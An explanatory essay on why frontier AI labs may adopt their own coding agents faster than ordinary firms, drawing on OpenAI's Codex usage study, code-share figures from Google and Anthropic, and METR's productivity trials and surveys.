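# Why frontier AI labs may adopt their own models faster than ordinary firms

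## What does it mean to adopt AI, and why does it usually take firms so long?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An ordinary firm, such as a bank or a ten-person software start-up, buys or licenses AI models and does not train frontier ones. Labs sell their models to ordinary firms, but their own staff also use them to write code, run experiments and draft documents, often before any customer can. A lab might therefore put a new model to work sooner than its customers do. If so, the extra use might also help it build the next model sooner. Such an increase in the rate at which a lab improves its models is called research acceleration, and it is distinct from an increase in how much AI the lab uses.

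### What counts as adoption

Labs first train a model and then run it. Running a trained model is called inference. For example, when a lawyer asks a chatbot to summarise a lease, the lab's computers perform inference. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. A one-page letter is several hundred tokens. Labs charge for much of their service by the token, and researchers count tokens to measure how heavily people use a model.

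A chatbot mostly answers questions, while a coding agent carries out a software task in many steps by reading files, running commands and changing code. For example, if an online shop charges some customers twice, an engineer can describe the fault to a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The agent searches the payment code, edits the faulty lines, runs the tests and returns a fix for the engineer to check.

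Adoption means regular use of a tool in real work. Its breadth is the number of people who use the tool, and its depth is how much of their work passes through it. At an insurer with 100 engineers, 90 might ask a chatbot one question a week. At a games studio of the same size, 20 might hand most of their coding to agents. The insurer has broader adoption, but far more work passes through AI at the studio. A survey that measures only whether people use AI would rank the insurer first. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts both users and tokens.

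*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. If a lab opens a model to its engineers in March and to customers in May, the model is in internal deployment from March to May. Access within the lab can range from the whole company to a few teams or executives, according to Apollo Research's 2025 summary of the same work.

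The adoption lag is the time between when a model can do a kind of work and when people routinely use it for that work. If a model can write the tests for a bank's billing software in January, but the bank's developers don't start relying on it for that until October, the lag is nine months.

The hard part of that definition is deciding when the lag starts. In an early 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people blame slow diffusion when the real problem is gaps in the models' abilities. He said an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, since it can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer can "hire" any number of copies of a model it has already vetted. Yet firms keep hiring people. Patel himself hires them for jobs like picking the best clips from a transcript, where he rates the models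 at perhaps seven out of ten and cannot coach them to improve as he would a person. If he is right about such jobs, their adoption lag has not started, because the models cannot yet do them well enough.

Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code. A developer at a large company can set it up as easily as a developer at a start-up, and it is equally capable for both, but he said start-ups adopt such products "many months faster". He sells the product and was relying on conversations with customers, not a measured sample. His comparison is still useful because both groups have the same model, which removes most of the doubt about when the model became good enough.

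### Five steps from a capable model to routine use

The adoption lag is the time a firm takes to complete five steps: getting access to the tool, approving and buying it, connecting it to the firm's code and data, learning to use it, and reorganising work around it.

An ordinary firm cannot use a model until the lab releases it. Stix and colleagues expect that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some may stay there for as long as they are in use.

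Procurement is the process by which a firm approves and buys an outside product, including legal, security and budget review. In a survey of enterprise software buyers by Levelpath, which sells procurement software, 57% of traditional software purchases took 11 weeks or more from the time of need to final approval, according to IT Brew's *Why does buying software take so long?* For AI software worth more than $10,000, the figure was 72%. Levelpath lists security review (58%) and contract review (54%) among the causes of delay, and adds that security review takes longer when a tool sends sensitive data through a model. Levelpath benefits if purchasing looks slow, so its figures call for some caution, but Amodei describes much the same process from the seller's side. He says a large customer has to complete legal, security and compliance checks. Its leaders have to be convinced that spending,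 say, $50 million makes sense, and then explain to the managers below them how 3,000 developers will get the tool. He also says that many large firms now take shortcuts through their usual procurement because they want Claude Code so much.

Firms can also refuse to approve an AI tool. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 people about barriers to AI. Those from larger companies reported that strict rules on where data may go barred them from using public AI models and left them with the company's internal tools.

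A firm then has to connect the tool to its existing systems. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes CodeGen, a coding agent that the company Zup Innovation built for corporate software teams. Such an agent has to work with real codebases, complicated build systems, internal tools and the automated pipelines that test and release code. Many organisations are building similar agents at the same time without sharing what they learn, and the paper suggests that each is probably rediscovering the same failures. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) covers twelve companies. In four, experiments were clearly more advanced than the AI used in everyday development work. Five used AI only as an assistant and reported no more ambitious trials. One recurring barrier was that code, documentation, requirements and regulations were scattered across sources that different parties maintained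 independently.

Next, developers have to learn a different way of working. The German interviewees described a move from writing code to reviewing and debugging what the AI had written. Developers have to find out which tasks to hand over, how to describe them and how far to trust the result, while remaining accountable for it.

Reorganisation differs from learning because no individual can do it alone. Suppose agents let every engineer in a firm produce three times as many code changes, but the same two senior engineers must still approve each one. Most of the extra changes will wait for review. The firm gains little from its engineers' skill with agents until it changes who reviews what.

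### A worked example

The table compares an insurer and a frontier lab that receive the same model, counting weeks from the day the model can first do a job such as fixing routine bugs. The numbers are invented, except for the insurer's 16 weeks for approval, which match the cycle Levelpath gives for AI purchases.

| Step | Insurer (weeks) | Lab (weeks) | Weeks the lab saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | 8 | 1 | 7 |
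| Approval and purchase | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Connecting to code and data | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Learning to use it | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Reorganising work | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 86 | 41 | 45 |

Of the 45 weeks the lab saves, 29 come from access, approval and connection. It doesn't have to wait for a release or sign a contract with an outside vendor (though it still has to check security), and it can build the tool around its own code. These three steps take the insurer 34 weeks and the lab 5, so the lab is almost seven times as fast at them, but only about twice as fast over the whole lag. Staff who already know earlier models may learn the new one sooner, but they still have to learn it. Reorganisation shrinks by a quarter, the smallest proportion of any step, because the lab too must change who does what and who checks it, and this takes up 30 of its 41 weeks. Removing the lab's remaining approval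 step would save it one week.

The sum simplifies adoption in two ways. Real firms overlap the steps, for instance by training staff while the lawyers are still reading the contract. The table also covers only a first purchase. When the same vendor releases its next model, the insurer already has a contract and a connected tool. If approval and connection then take 2 weeks each, with everything else unchanged, the insurer's total falls to 64 weeks and the lab's advantage shrinks from 45 weeks to 23. A lab's advantage should therefore be larger for a new kind of tool than for an upgrade.

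### Why reorganisation is usually the slowest step

The best-known historical case is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 paper comparing the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator. The first central power stations opened in 1881. By 1899, electric motors still supplied under 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online reading guide to David's paper. Electricity's share of manufacturing power was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). Productivity growth also came late. Manufacturing output relative to the capital and labour used had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

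The delay had to do with how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners built upwards to keep the shafts short and braced the walls to support them. When they first bought electric motors, they mostly kept this arrangement and used each motor to turn a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. This "group drive" changed little. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Owners could then put up light, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order that material passed through them, and alter one department without stopping the entire plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers the energy savings less important than the extra output that industry got from the same capital and labour.

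Few owners would scrap a steam plant that still worked, so the new layout spread mainly as they built new factories, and architects and engineers had to learn the design site by site. Reorganisation was a large part of the cause, but energy prices and wages also contributed. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914–17, and wages rose sharply once mass immigration from Europe ended, which gave owners another reason to change how they used labour. David estimates, according to the reading guide, that the spread of electric motors accounts for about half of the acceleration in the 1920s.

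In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) generalise this history to all technologies with many uses, including AI. They argue that a firm must develop new skills, processes and organisation before it gains from such a technology. Firms invest in these changes early, but their accounts mostly do not record the spending as investment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 engineers produce 100 units of software a year. Their firm assigns ten of them to rewrite its procedures and train colleagues. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by a tenth, even though the ten engineers are doing valuable work. Later all 100 return to ordinary work, using the new procedures, and output reaches 120. Measured productivity then rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because the earlier investment was not counted. Measured productivity is therefore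 too low at first and too high later, and a plot of this error over time is shaped like a J.

There is some direct evidence of such a dip with AI. Using US Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that manufacturers that adopted industrial AI lost productivity and profit at first and gained later. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "requires systemic change", with friction "particularly for established firms". The data cover factories and predate coding agents, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular length of delay. For the economy as a whole, the question was still unsettled in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Brynjolfsson saw a sharp downward revision of 2025 job gains, alongside continued output growth, as a sign that the payoff was starting. The economist Torsten Slok,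 however, found no sign of AI in the employment, productivity or inflation figures and would not say whether a J-curve existed.

Software workflows, however, are far easier to rebuild than factories. A team can try a new way of reviewing code for a week, drop it if it fails, and pass it to many other teams if it works. AI can also do some of the rebuilding. Amodei gives the example of an old program that checks software before release and needs rewriting before a new tool will work. He says the model can rewrite it, but somebody has to tell it to, and the work takes time.

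According to the reading guide, David had already pointed out that a firm's data and procedures do not wear out as a building does, so the passage of time never forces anyone to redesign them. The owner of a steam plant eventually has to build a new one, but a twenty-year-old claims system may run for another twenty years. Cheap rebuilding makes change less expensive, but it does not prompt a firm to change. Firms also have to change more than their software. For example, someone has to decide who is responsible for a faulty change that an agent wrote. Cheap rebuilding does make electrification's forty years a poor forecast for coding agents. It gives less reason to think that reorganisation will stop being the slowest step, since a developer can install a coding agent very quickly.

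Frontier labs may adopt new models faster than ordinary firms, in breadth, depth or both. A separate test is needed to show whether the difference comes from specific features of labs, such as early access, in-house tools, skilled staff, large budgets and the absence of procurement. Labs could also be faster because they are young software companies full of programmers. In Amodei's comparison, start-ups adopt months ahead of large enterprises, even though they are ordinary customers.

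## How large is the gap between a lab and its customers?

The most detailed comparison covers only OpenAI and its coding agent, Codex. Johnston and colleagues found that in June 2026 almost all of OpenAI's staff used Codex, compared with 17.3% of the people who used OpenAI's products at other organisations. They judged that these organisations were using agents much as OpenAI had in the second half of 2025, which puts them roughly 6 to 11 months behind. This comparison relies on records of how people used the product, unlike Amodei's comparison of start-ups with large enterprises.

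### How the comparison works

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as a command-line tool for developers. It later added desktop apps and opened Codex to more of its customers. Johnston and colleagues divided users into three groups by type of account: individual users, who have free or paid personal plans; organisational users, who have the Business or Enterprise plans that companies buy; and OpenAI's own workers.

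The main figures cover the 28 days up to 11 June 2026. Among people in a group who had used ChatGPT or Codex, breadth is the share who had used Codex at least once. Depth is Codex's share of all the tokens the two products generated for the group. Breadth is a weak measure of regular use, because an engineer who tried Codex for one afternoon and gave up counts the same as one who runs it all day.

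No researcher read the messages. Where the study needed to know who a user was or what they wanted, AI models sorted the records into categories:

- **Occupation.** GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted customers' job titles into occupations and levels of seniority. This covered only firms with good records of job titles. At the median firm, OpenAI had titles for 84.2% of workers.
- **Type of user.** A classifier labelled each request as software development, other work or personal use, and each user got the label that came up most often. In a check on a small sample of employees, it labelled over 90% of engineers as developers.
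- **Type of task.** Another classifier sorted requests into categories such as fixing bugs or writing documents. For the two outside groups, this used a 4% sample of users.
- **Difficulty.** GPT-5 mini estimated how long each task would take an experienced person, using 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had let OpenAI train on their data. On 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers (1 would be a perfect match).

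The user growth rate comes from a separate 3% sample. The difficulty estimates cover only individual users, so they cannot show whether OpenAI's staff hand over harder work than its customers do. The main figures on breadth and depth don't depend on these classifiers, because they use only account type and counts of users and tokens.

### Breadth and depth

Johnston and colleagues describe Codex use inside OpenAI as nearly universal. The Next Web reports a figure of nearly 98% in *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*. The lower two rows of the table include only people who already use Codex, and they cover one week instead of 28 days.

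| | OpenAI workers | Organisational users | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex at least once in 28 days | about 98% | 17.3% | under 1% |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used a saved "skill" | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

The share of people who use Codex is almost six times as high at OpenAI as among its organisational customers, but Codex's share of tokens is only about 1.6 times as high. The token gap is smaller because the few outsiders who use Codex get a lot of output from it. Suppose ChatGPT generates an average of one unit of text for each of 100 organisational users, or 100 units in all. If Codex accounts for 63.3% of the combined total, it must generate about 172 units. Only about 17 of the 100 use Codex, so each gets about ten units from it on average.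 For individual users, the same calculation gives at least 20 units per Codex user.

That doesn't mean a Codex user gets ten times as much done. An agent generates text at every step of a long task, including commands and code that it later replaces. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a set of statistics on its business customers, partly attributes the rapid growth in agents' token use to the extra computation that long tasks need.

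The same split is wider among engineers at customer firms. Codex generated 26.8% of output tokens for the average engineer, but 88.3% for all the engineers combined. The combined figure gives more weight to engineers who generate more tokens.

A made-up example of 100 engineers roughly reproduces both numbers. Suppose 72 of them use only ChatGPT and generate one unit of text each. The other 28 generate 30 units each, 96% of it with Codex. The average of the engineers' individual Codex shares is 28 × 96% ÷ 100, or about 27%. The group as a whole generates 72 + 840 = 912 units, of which 806, or 88%, come from Codex. The group's share is much higher because the engineers who use Codex generate far more text than the others.

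The average OpenAI engineer, by comparison, generates 99% of output tokens with Codex, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a companion post to the study. Both this figure and the customers' 26.8% cover only engineers, so OpenAI's unusually technical workforce cannot explain the gap. But the customers' pooled figure of 88.3% is not far below OpenAI's, which suggests that customers' engineers who use Codex rely on it almost as heavily, relative to ChatGPT, as OpenAI's do, and that most of the gap on this measure comes from engineers who haven't started using it.

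### Differences among people who already use Codex

OpenAI's share of tokens is already 99.8%, so this measure can show almost no further growth. Two people with the same share can also work very differently. One might give an agent a single job and watch it finish, while the other keeps five agents running and spends the day checking their work.

Johnston and colleagues counted how many agents each person ran at once during the week before 11 June. They treated two agents as simultaneous if they worked in separate threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. Among organisational users of Codex, 67.4% never ran two at once, and most of the rest never ran more than two. At OpenAI only 10.7% never ran two at once, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. Thirty seconds is a short overlap, and a customer who ran Codex alongside another company's agent would be counted as running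 only one. Even so, the difference is large, and it concerns how people organise their work, which is usually the slowest part of adoption.

The typical OpenAI employee's use of agents looks more modest when measured by running time. The researchers added up the time each person's agents were active in a day, counting pauses of up to 30 minutes but not longer ones, when an agent was usually waiting for its user. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours, less than a third of an agent-workday (eight hours of running time by one agent). Codex generates 99.8% of the tokens at the company, but the median employee still had no agent running for most of the day.

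OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile were far above this, running about 71 hours of agent time in an average day. That is almost nine agent-workdays, or three agents working around the clock. The figure had grown by nearly 88% since 7 April. Running times were substantially lower outside OpenAI, and the 99th percentile among organisational users rose by only about 25% over the study period, so the gap between the heaviest users inside and outside the lab was widening. Use inside OpenAI kept rising after the study ended. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

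Skills are saved instructions, such as a team's rules for drawing charts, that users can reuse instead of explaining the same job to an agent each time. Almost every Codex user at OpenAI used at least one in the week to 11 June, compared with fewer than a third at other organisations. Outside use was growing quickly, though. Across all Codex users, the share who used a skill in a given week rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% in June.

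### How many months behind?

A percentage gap is hard to interpret on its own, because a group at 17% might reach 98% within months or never. Another way to measure the gap is to pick a level of use and compare dates:

lag = date when customers reached that level − date when the lab reached it

Johnston and colleagues write that patterns of use inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025 looked "quite similar" to those in outside organisations in June 2026. In both cases, engineers did most of their AI work with agents while other departments trailed. They don't calculate a lag, but these dates imply one of between 6 months (counting from December 2025) and 11 months (counting from July 2025).

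Two dated figures help check that judgement. The Next Web reports that roughly 40% of OpenAI employees used Codex in August 2025, more than twice the 17.3% that outside organisations had reached by June 2026. OpenAI must therefore have passed 17.3% before August 2025. OpenAI also says its average engineer had shifted most of their use to Codex by December 2025, so Codex's share of that engineer's use must have passed 26.8% some time earlier.

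| Measure | Customers, June 2026 | When OpenAI was at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pattern of use | similar to OpenAI's earlier pattern | July to December 2025 | 6 to 11 months |
| Share of people using Codex | 17.3% | before August 2025 | more than 10 months |
| Codex share of the average engineer's tokens | 26.8% | before December 2025 | more than 6 months |

Codex came out 14 months before June 2026, so customers could be at most 14 months behind OpenAI's staff in breadth of use, unless staff were already using it widely before release. That puts the lag in breadth at about 10 to 14 months, which is at or above the top of the range implied by the general comparison. For engineers' depth of use, the dates are consistent with a lag of 6 months or more.

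Measuring the lag this way avoids having to decide when the model became good enough. Suppose Codex became good enough to fix routine bugs in May 2025, OpenAI's engineers were regularly using it for that by September, and a customer's engineers were doing the same by June 2026. The adoption lags are 4 and 13 months, a difference of 9. If Codex instead became good enough in July 2025, the lags are 2 and 11 months, and the difference is still 9.

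This works only if Codex became good enough for both groups at the same time. Codex may have been able to handle OpenAI's code well before it could handle an insurer's twenty-year-old claims system. In that case, some of the customer's nine months would be due to Codex's limits, and Patel's objection to blaming slow diffusion would apply to that part.

Customers who took up Codex in spring 2026 were only then reaching the level of use that OpenAI's staff had reached in summer 2025, even though the customers had better models and easier apps. If their tools had been no better, they might have been further behind.

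Although customers lag OpenAI by 10 months, they could take much longer than that to reach its June 2026 level of 98%. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that almost no organisational users were on Codex in August 2025. Over the next 10 months, their share rose by about 17 percentage points while OpenAI's rose by about 58, so the gap doubled from about 40 points to about 81. If customers kept adding 17 points every 10 months, they would need almost four more years to reach 98%.

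A straight-line projection is probably too pessimistic, because outside use was speeding up. OpenAI reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June 2026, according to *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of code written by agents. By late August the number had passed 20 million, as the Chinese outlet Huxiu reported in *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). The August count may include ChatGPT Work, a related product for office tasks, and neither number gives the share of people at organisations who use agents. But a fourfold rise in about two months means the 17.3% figure was probably out of date by the end of the summer.

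### Agents that OpenAI cannot see

OpenAI's records cover only its own products. If an engineer at one of its customers uses ChatGPT for questions and another company's agent for code, the study would count them as someone who doesn't use agents. Such engineers are probably common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that the leading coding agents in the 2026 Stack Overflow survey of more than 30,000 developers were Claude Code, at 66%, and GitHub Copilot, at 59%. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* cites an estimate that Claude Code had about as many weekly users in June as Codex did. Large organisations have adopted these rivals too. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and a version of GitHub Copilot, where engineers who took up the tools then completed about 24% more code changes.

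OpenAI's staff have an obvious reason to use Codex instead of a competitor's product, so leaving out rival products mostly lowers the figures for customers. As a rough calculation, suppose that for every organisational user on Codex, another uses only a rival agent. Breadth outside OpenAI would double to about 35%, still barely a third of OpenAI's level. It would also be below the 40% that OpenAI had reached in August 2025, so the lag on breadth would stay above ten months. With two such people for every Codex user, breadth would be 52% and the lag would probably fall below ten months. Closing the gap completely would take almost five such people for every Codex user.

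Engineers are the most likely to use rival agents, so their figures are less certain. Doubling the average engineer's 26.8% to allow for this gives about 54%, close to where OpenAI's own engineers were around December 2025, so the lag would be about six months. Counting rival agents could plausibly remove much of the measured gap among engineers, but it is unlikely to remove most of the gap across whole organisations.

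Another weakness of the depth figures is that they compare Codex only with ChatGPT. A person who sends Codex one request a month and never opens ChatGPT has a Codex share of 100%. OpenAI's 99.8% is Codex's share of the output from those two products, not a measure of how much of the company's work AI does. (Labs separately publish the share of code that AI writes, which is a different measure.) The figures would also omit any agent that a firm had built for itself, like Zup's CodeGen.

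People can also use Codex as a chatbot. In the week before 11 June, about 40% of Codex exchanges involved no outside tool, such as a command or a web search, while about 22% of ChatGPT exchanges did involve one. Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect sign of whether someone is delegating work. Still, if OpenAI's staff now ask Codex the quick questions they once asked ChatGPT, Codex's share rises even though the work is the same. Comparing how many agents people run at once avoids this problem, and by that measure the gap between OpenAI and its customers is still very large.

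### Customers are not typical firms

Although rival agents make the gap look too large, the study's choice of customers has the opposite effect. Every organisational user in the study works somewhere that already pays OpenAI, and the percentages count only people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the past 28 days. This leaves out firms such as a bank still reviewing its first AI contract, as well as employees who have a ChatGPT account but don't use it. The average ordinary firm is probably further behind OpenAI than the average customer is.

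Usage also varies widely among customers. OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user. In January 2026, the top tenth of firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as firms in the middle of the ranking, and by June they generated 8.3 times as many. The difference was largest among information and technology firms, at 11.7 times, and smallest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times. A few heavy users therefore have a large effect on any figure that pools tokens, including the 63.3%, and a typical customer is likely well below that figure.

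Even the leading customers were much closer to typical firms than to OpenAI on one measure of depth, the use of plugins, which connect an agent to a company's data and software. Each week 21% of active users at the top tenth of firms used plugins, compared with 9% at typical firms and 95% at OpenAI.

Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what a model can do, people would use it in similar ways wherever it was available. Since they don't, other factors must matter too, such as access to files, staff skills and managers' expectations. The argument is stronger for differences between customers, who can all buy the same models, than for the difference between customers and OpenAI, whose staff may also have models that nobody else can use yet.

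All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. Two of them, David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of the University of Pennsylvania, worked on the study as paid contractors. OpenAI sells Codex, and a large gap helps its sales pitch by suggesting that customers need to catch up. The Next Web points out that nobody outside the company has verified the numbers. It also criticises the paper for not addressing whether OpenAI encourages its staff to use Codex. That criticism is too strong, because the paper describes a company-wide effort to adopt Codex, with training sessions, and reports that staff face no limits on how much AI they use. The paper also calls OpenAI an "unusually favorable environment" for agents and warns that the company is not representative. Counts of users and tokens leave less room for interpretation than survey answers would, but only OpenAI has the records needed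 to check them.

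## How far can the labs' own figures be trusted?

The labs' own figures are good evidence that their staff use AI heavily, but much weaker evidence of how much more work those staff get done. Nearly all the figures come from companies that sell the tools. One of the best known appears in Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), an announcement for cloud customers in which Google calls itself "customer zero" for its own technology. Another comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 as the company prepared to go public, according to Fortune (2026).

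Labs publish usage logs, which are automatic records of things like how many people ran a coding agent last week. They also publish code shares, the proportion of a company's code that AI wrote, and staff estimates, which are employees' answers when asked how much more they produce with AI.

Suppose a lab's logs show that one engineer's agents ran for 30 hours last week, and its code records show that they wrote 90% of her code. Both numbers can be right even if she delivered no more than she used to, because she may have spent the week correcting the agents or building a tool that nobody needed. Her own estimate of how much more she got done does measure output, but it is the easiest of the three numbers to get wrong.

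### Usage logs

Logs like the ones Johnston and colleagues used in their comparison don't depend on people's memory, and they cover everyone who uses a product. They are less useful for judging whether the work was any good, because that requires interpreting the logs, and labs often use a model to do it.

Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model graded the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. But a fix that looks finished when the session ends can still break something a week later, so Anthropic's success rate is less trustworthy than its count of sessions.

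### What counts as AI-written code

Developers commit a change when they save it to a project's history, and merge it when they add it to the shared version that the whole team builds on. The most quoted figure for developers outside the labs is 42%, from the *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) by Sonar, which sells software that checks code for faults. This figure is hardly comparable with Google's and Anthropic's.

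| | Google | Anthropic | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 75% | over 80% | 42% |
| Date | April 2026 | May 2026 | October 2025 |
| What counts as AI's | code that AI generated and engineers approved | lines the company can attribute to Claude | code that AI "generated or significantly assisted" |
| Share of what | all new code | lines merged to production | code each person committed or contributed |
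| Method | unpublished | automatic attribution | developers' own estimates |
| Whose code | Google's | Anthropic's | 979 people who had used AI at work in the past year |

Google's announcement doesn't explain whether it counts lines or characters, or who gets the credit when an engineer edits what AI wrote. Its earlier figures show how much such choices matter. In June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, put the share at 50%, using this formula for code completion, in which AI suggests how to finish what a developer is typing:

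AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (typed characters + accepted AI characters)

The formula leaves out pasted code. Later that year, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code", as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* reported. The second figure probably covered code that the first left out, since Google's engineers are unlikely to have halved their use of AI within months. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) lists 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026 as a single trend, which is fair only if Google kept the same definition throughout.

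Anthropic gives more detail. Its leaders have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but that estimate includes scripts and experiments that never reach a product. The figure of over 80% covers only production code. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and because some of the lines not credited to Claude come from other automatic tools.

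A rough calculation supports this. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800. If Claude gets credit for 80% of those, the remaining 160 lines are still more than the engineer's whole output in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of the code. Engineers are unlikely to write more by hand now than they did then, so many of the 160 lines probably came from Claude or another tool.

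Sonar asked developers what percentage of the code they committed or contributed was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools". The 42% is an average of their answers, which nobody checked against their code. Sonar nevertheless says on its website that AI "accounts for 42% of committed code today".

An invented example shows how much these definitions can differ. In one week, a developer merges 1,000 lines of code, all of equal length. An agent writes 600 of them. The developer writes another 200 with code completion, which supplies half of their characters, and types the last 200 by hand after asking a chatbot for advice. The agent also writes 1,000 lines of scripts that the developer runs once and deletes.

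| Definition | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2024 formula for code completion | 100 ÷ (300 + 100) | 25% |
| Merged lines that the agent wrote | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
| All lines that the agent wrote, including scripts | 1,600 ÷ 2,000 | 80% |
| Merged lines that AI generated or significantly assisted | 1,000 ÷ 1,000 | 100% |

The same week's work can produce anything from 25% to 100% depending on the definition, so ranking Google, Anthropic and Sonar's respondents by their percentages would partly reflect differences in definition. Sonar's broad wording and its exclusion of people who don't use AI both raise its figure, while its earlier date lowers it. Its respondents expected their own share to reach 55% in 2026.

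Another survey gives a very different impression of ordinary firms. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a New Relic survey of 200 American technology managers at larger companies that already used AI for software. Of these managers, 67% said that AI generated or significantly refactored 51% to 75% of their organisation's weekly code. Those answers would put many customers close to Google's figure, but the managers were estimating other people's work, and the survey used yet another definition of AI-generated code.

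A code share is more useful for following one company over time. Anthropic's share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025 and had passed 80% by May 2026. Disagreements over how to attribute code could not plausibly explain a rise that large.

Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI wouldn't measure productivity. Google's engineers approve the AI code that makes up the 75%, but many of them dispute how useful the tools are, according to a 404 Media investigation summarised by the Chinese news site 环球网 in *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (2026). In October 2026, Pichai said the share was no longer relevant and that Google now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, 2026).

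### How well do people judge their own productivity?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

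In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers listed their planned tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer on average with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

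The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of AI now. The participants' misjudgment is still relevant, because they were experts judging work they had just done, and they got even the direction of the effect wrong.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an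 hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

Holding back a few tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two, for a total saving of 24 hours out of 100, or 24%. If the developer holds back those two, the trial will show a saving of only 10%. Agents also made the time records less reliable, since some developers did other work while an agent ran. In its February 2026 progress report, METR concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, but it had no trustworthy figure for how much.

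METR then surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers, and published the results in May 2026. It asked about speed and value separately, because faster work isn't always more valuable. For example, AI might let a researcher build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but this adds little value if the project barely needed a dashboard. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked one of the value questions for several dates, and the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

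These answers probably overstate the gains too. Respondents recalled a 30% gain in value for March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The people and the measures were different, but the contrast is still a reason for doubt. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. It could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

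METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff know about the earlier trial and correct for it, which would make their answers more accurate. But they may correct too much, or do work that AI helps with less.

The median speed gain among these mostly outside workers was threefold, not far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported. The questions differed, so this doesn't show that the real gains are similar, but it does make Anthropic's poll poor evidence of a large productivity gap between labs and everyone else.

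### A survey that could understate AI's abilities

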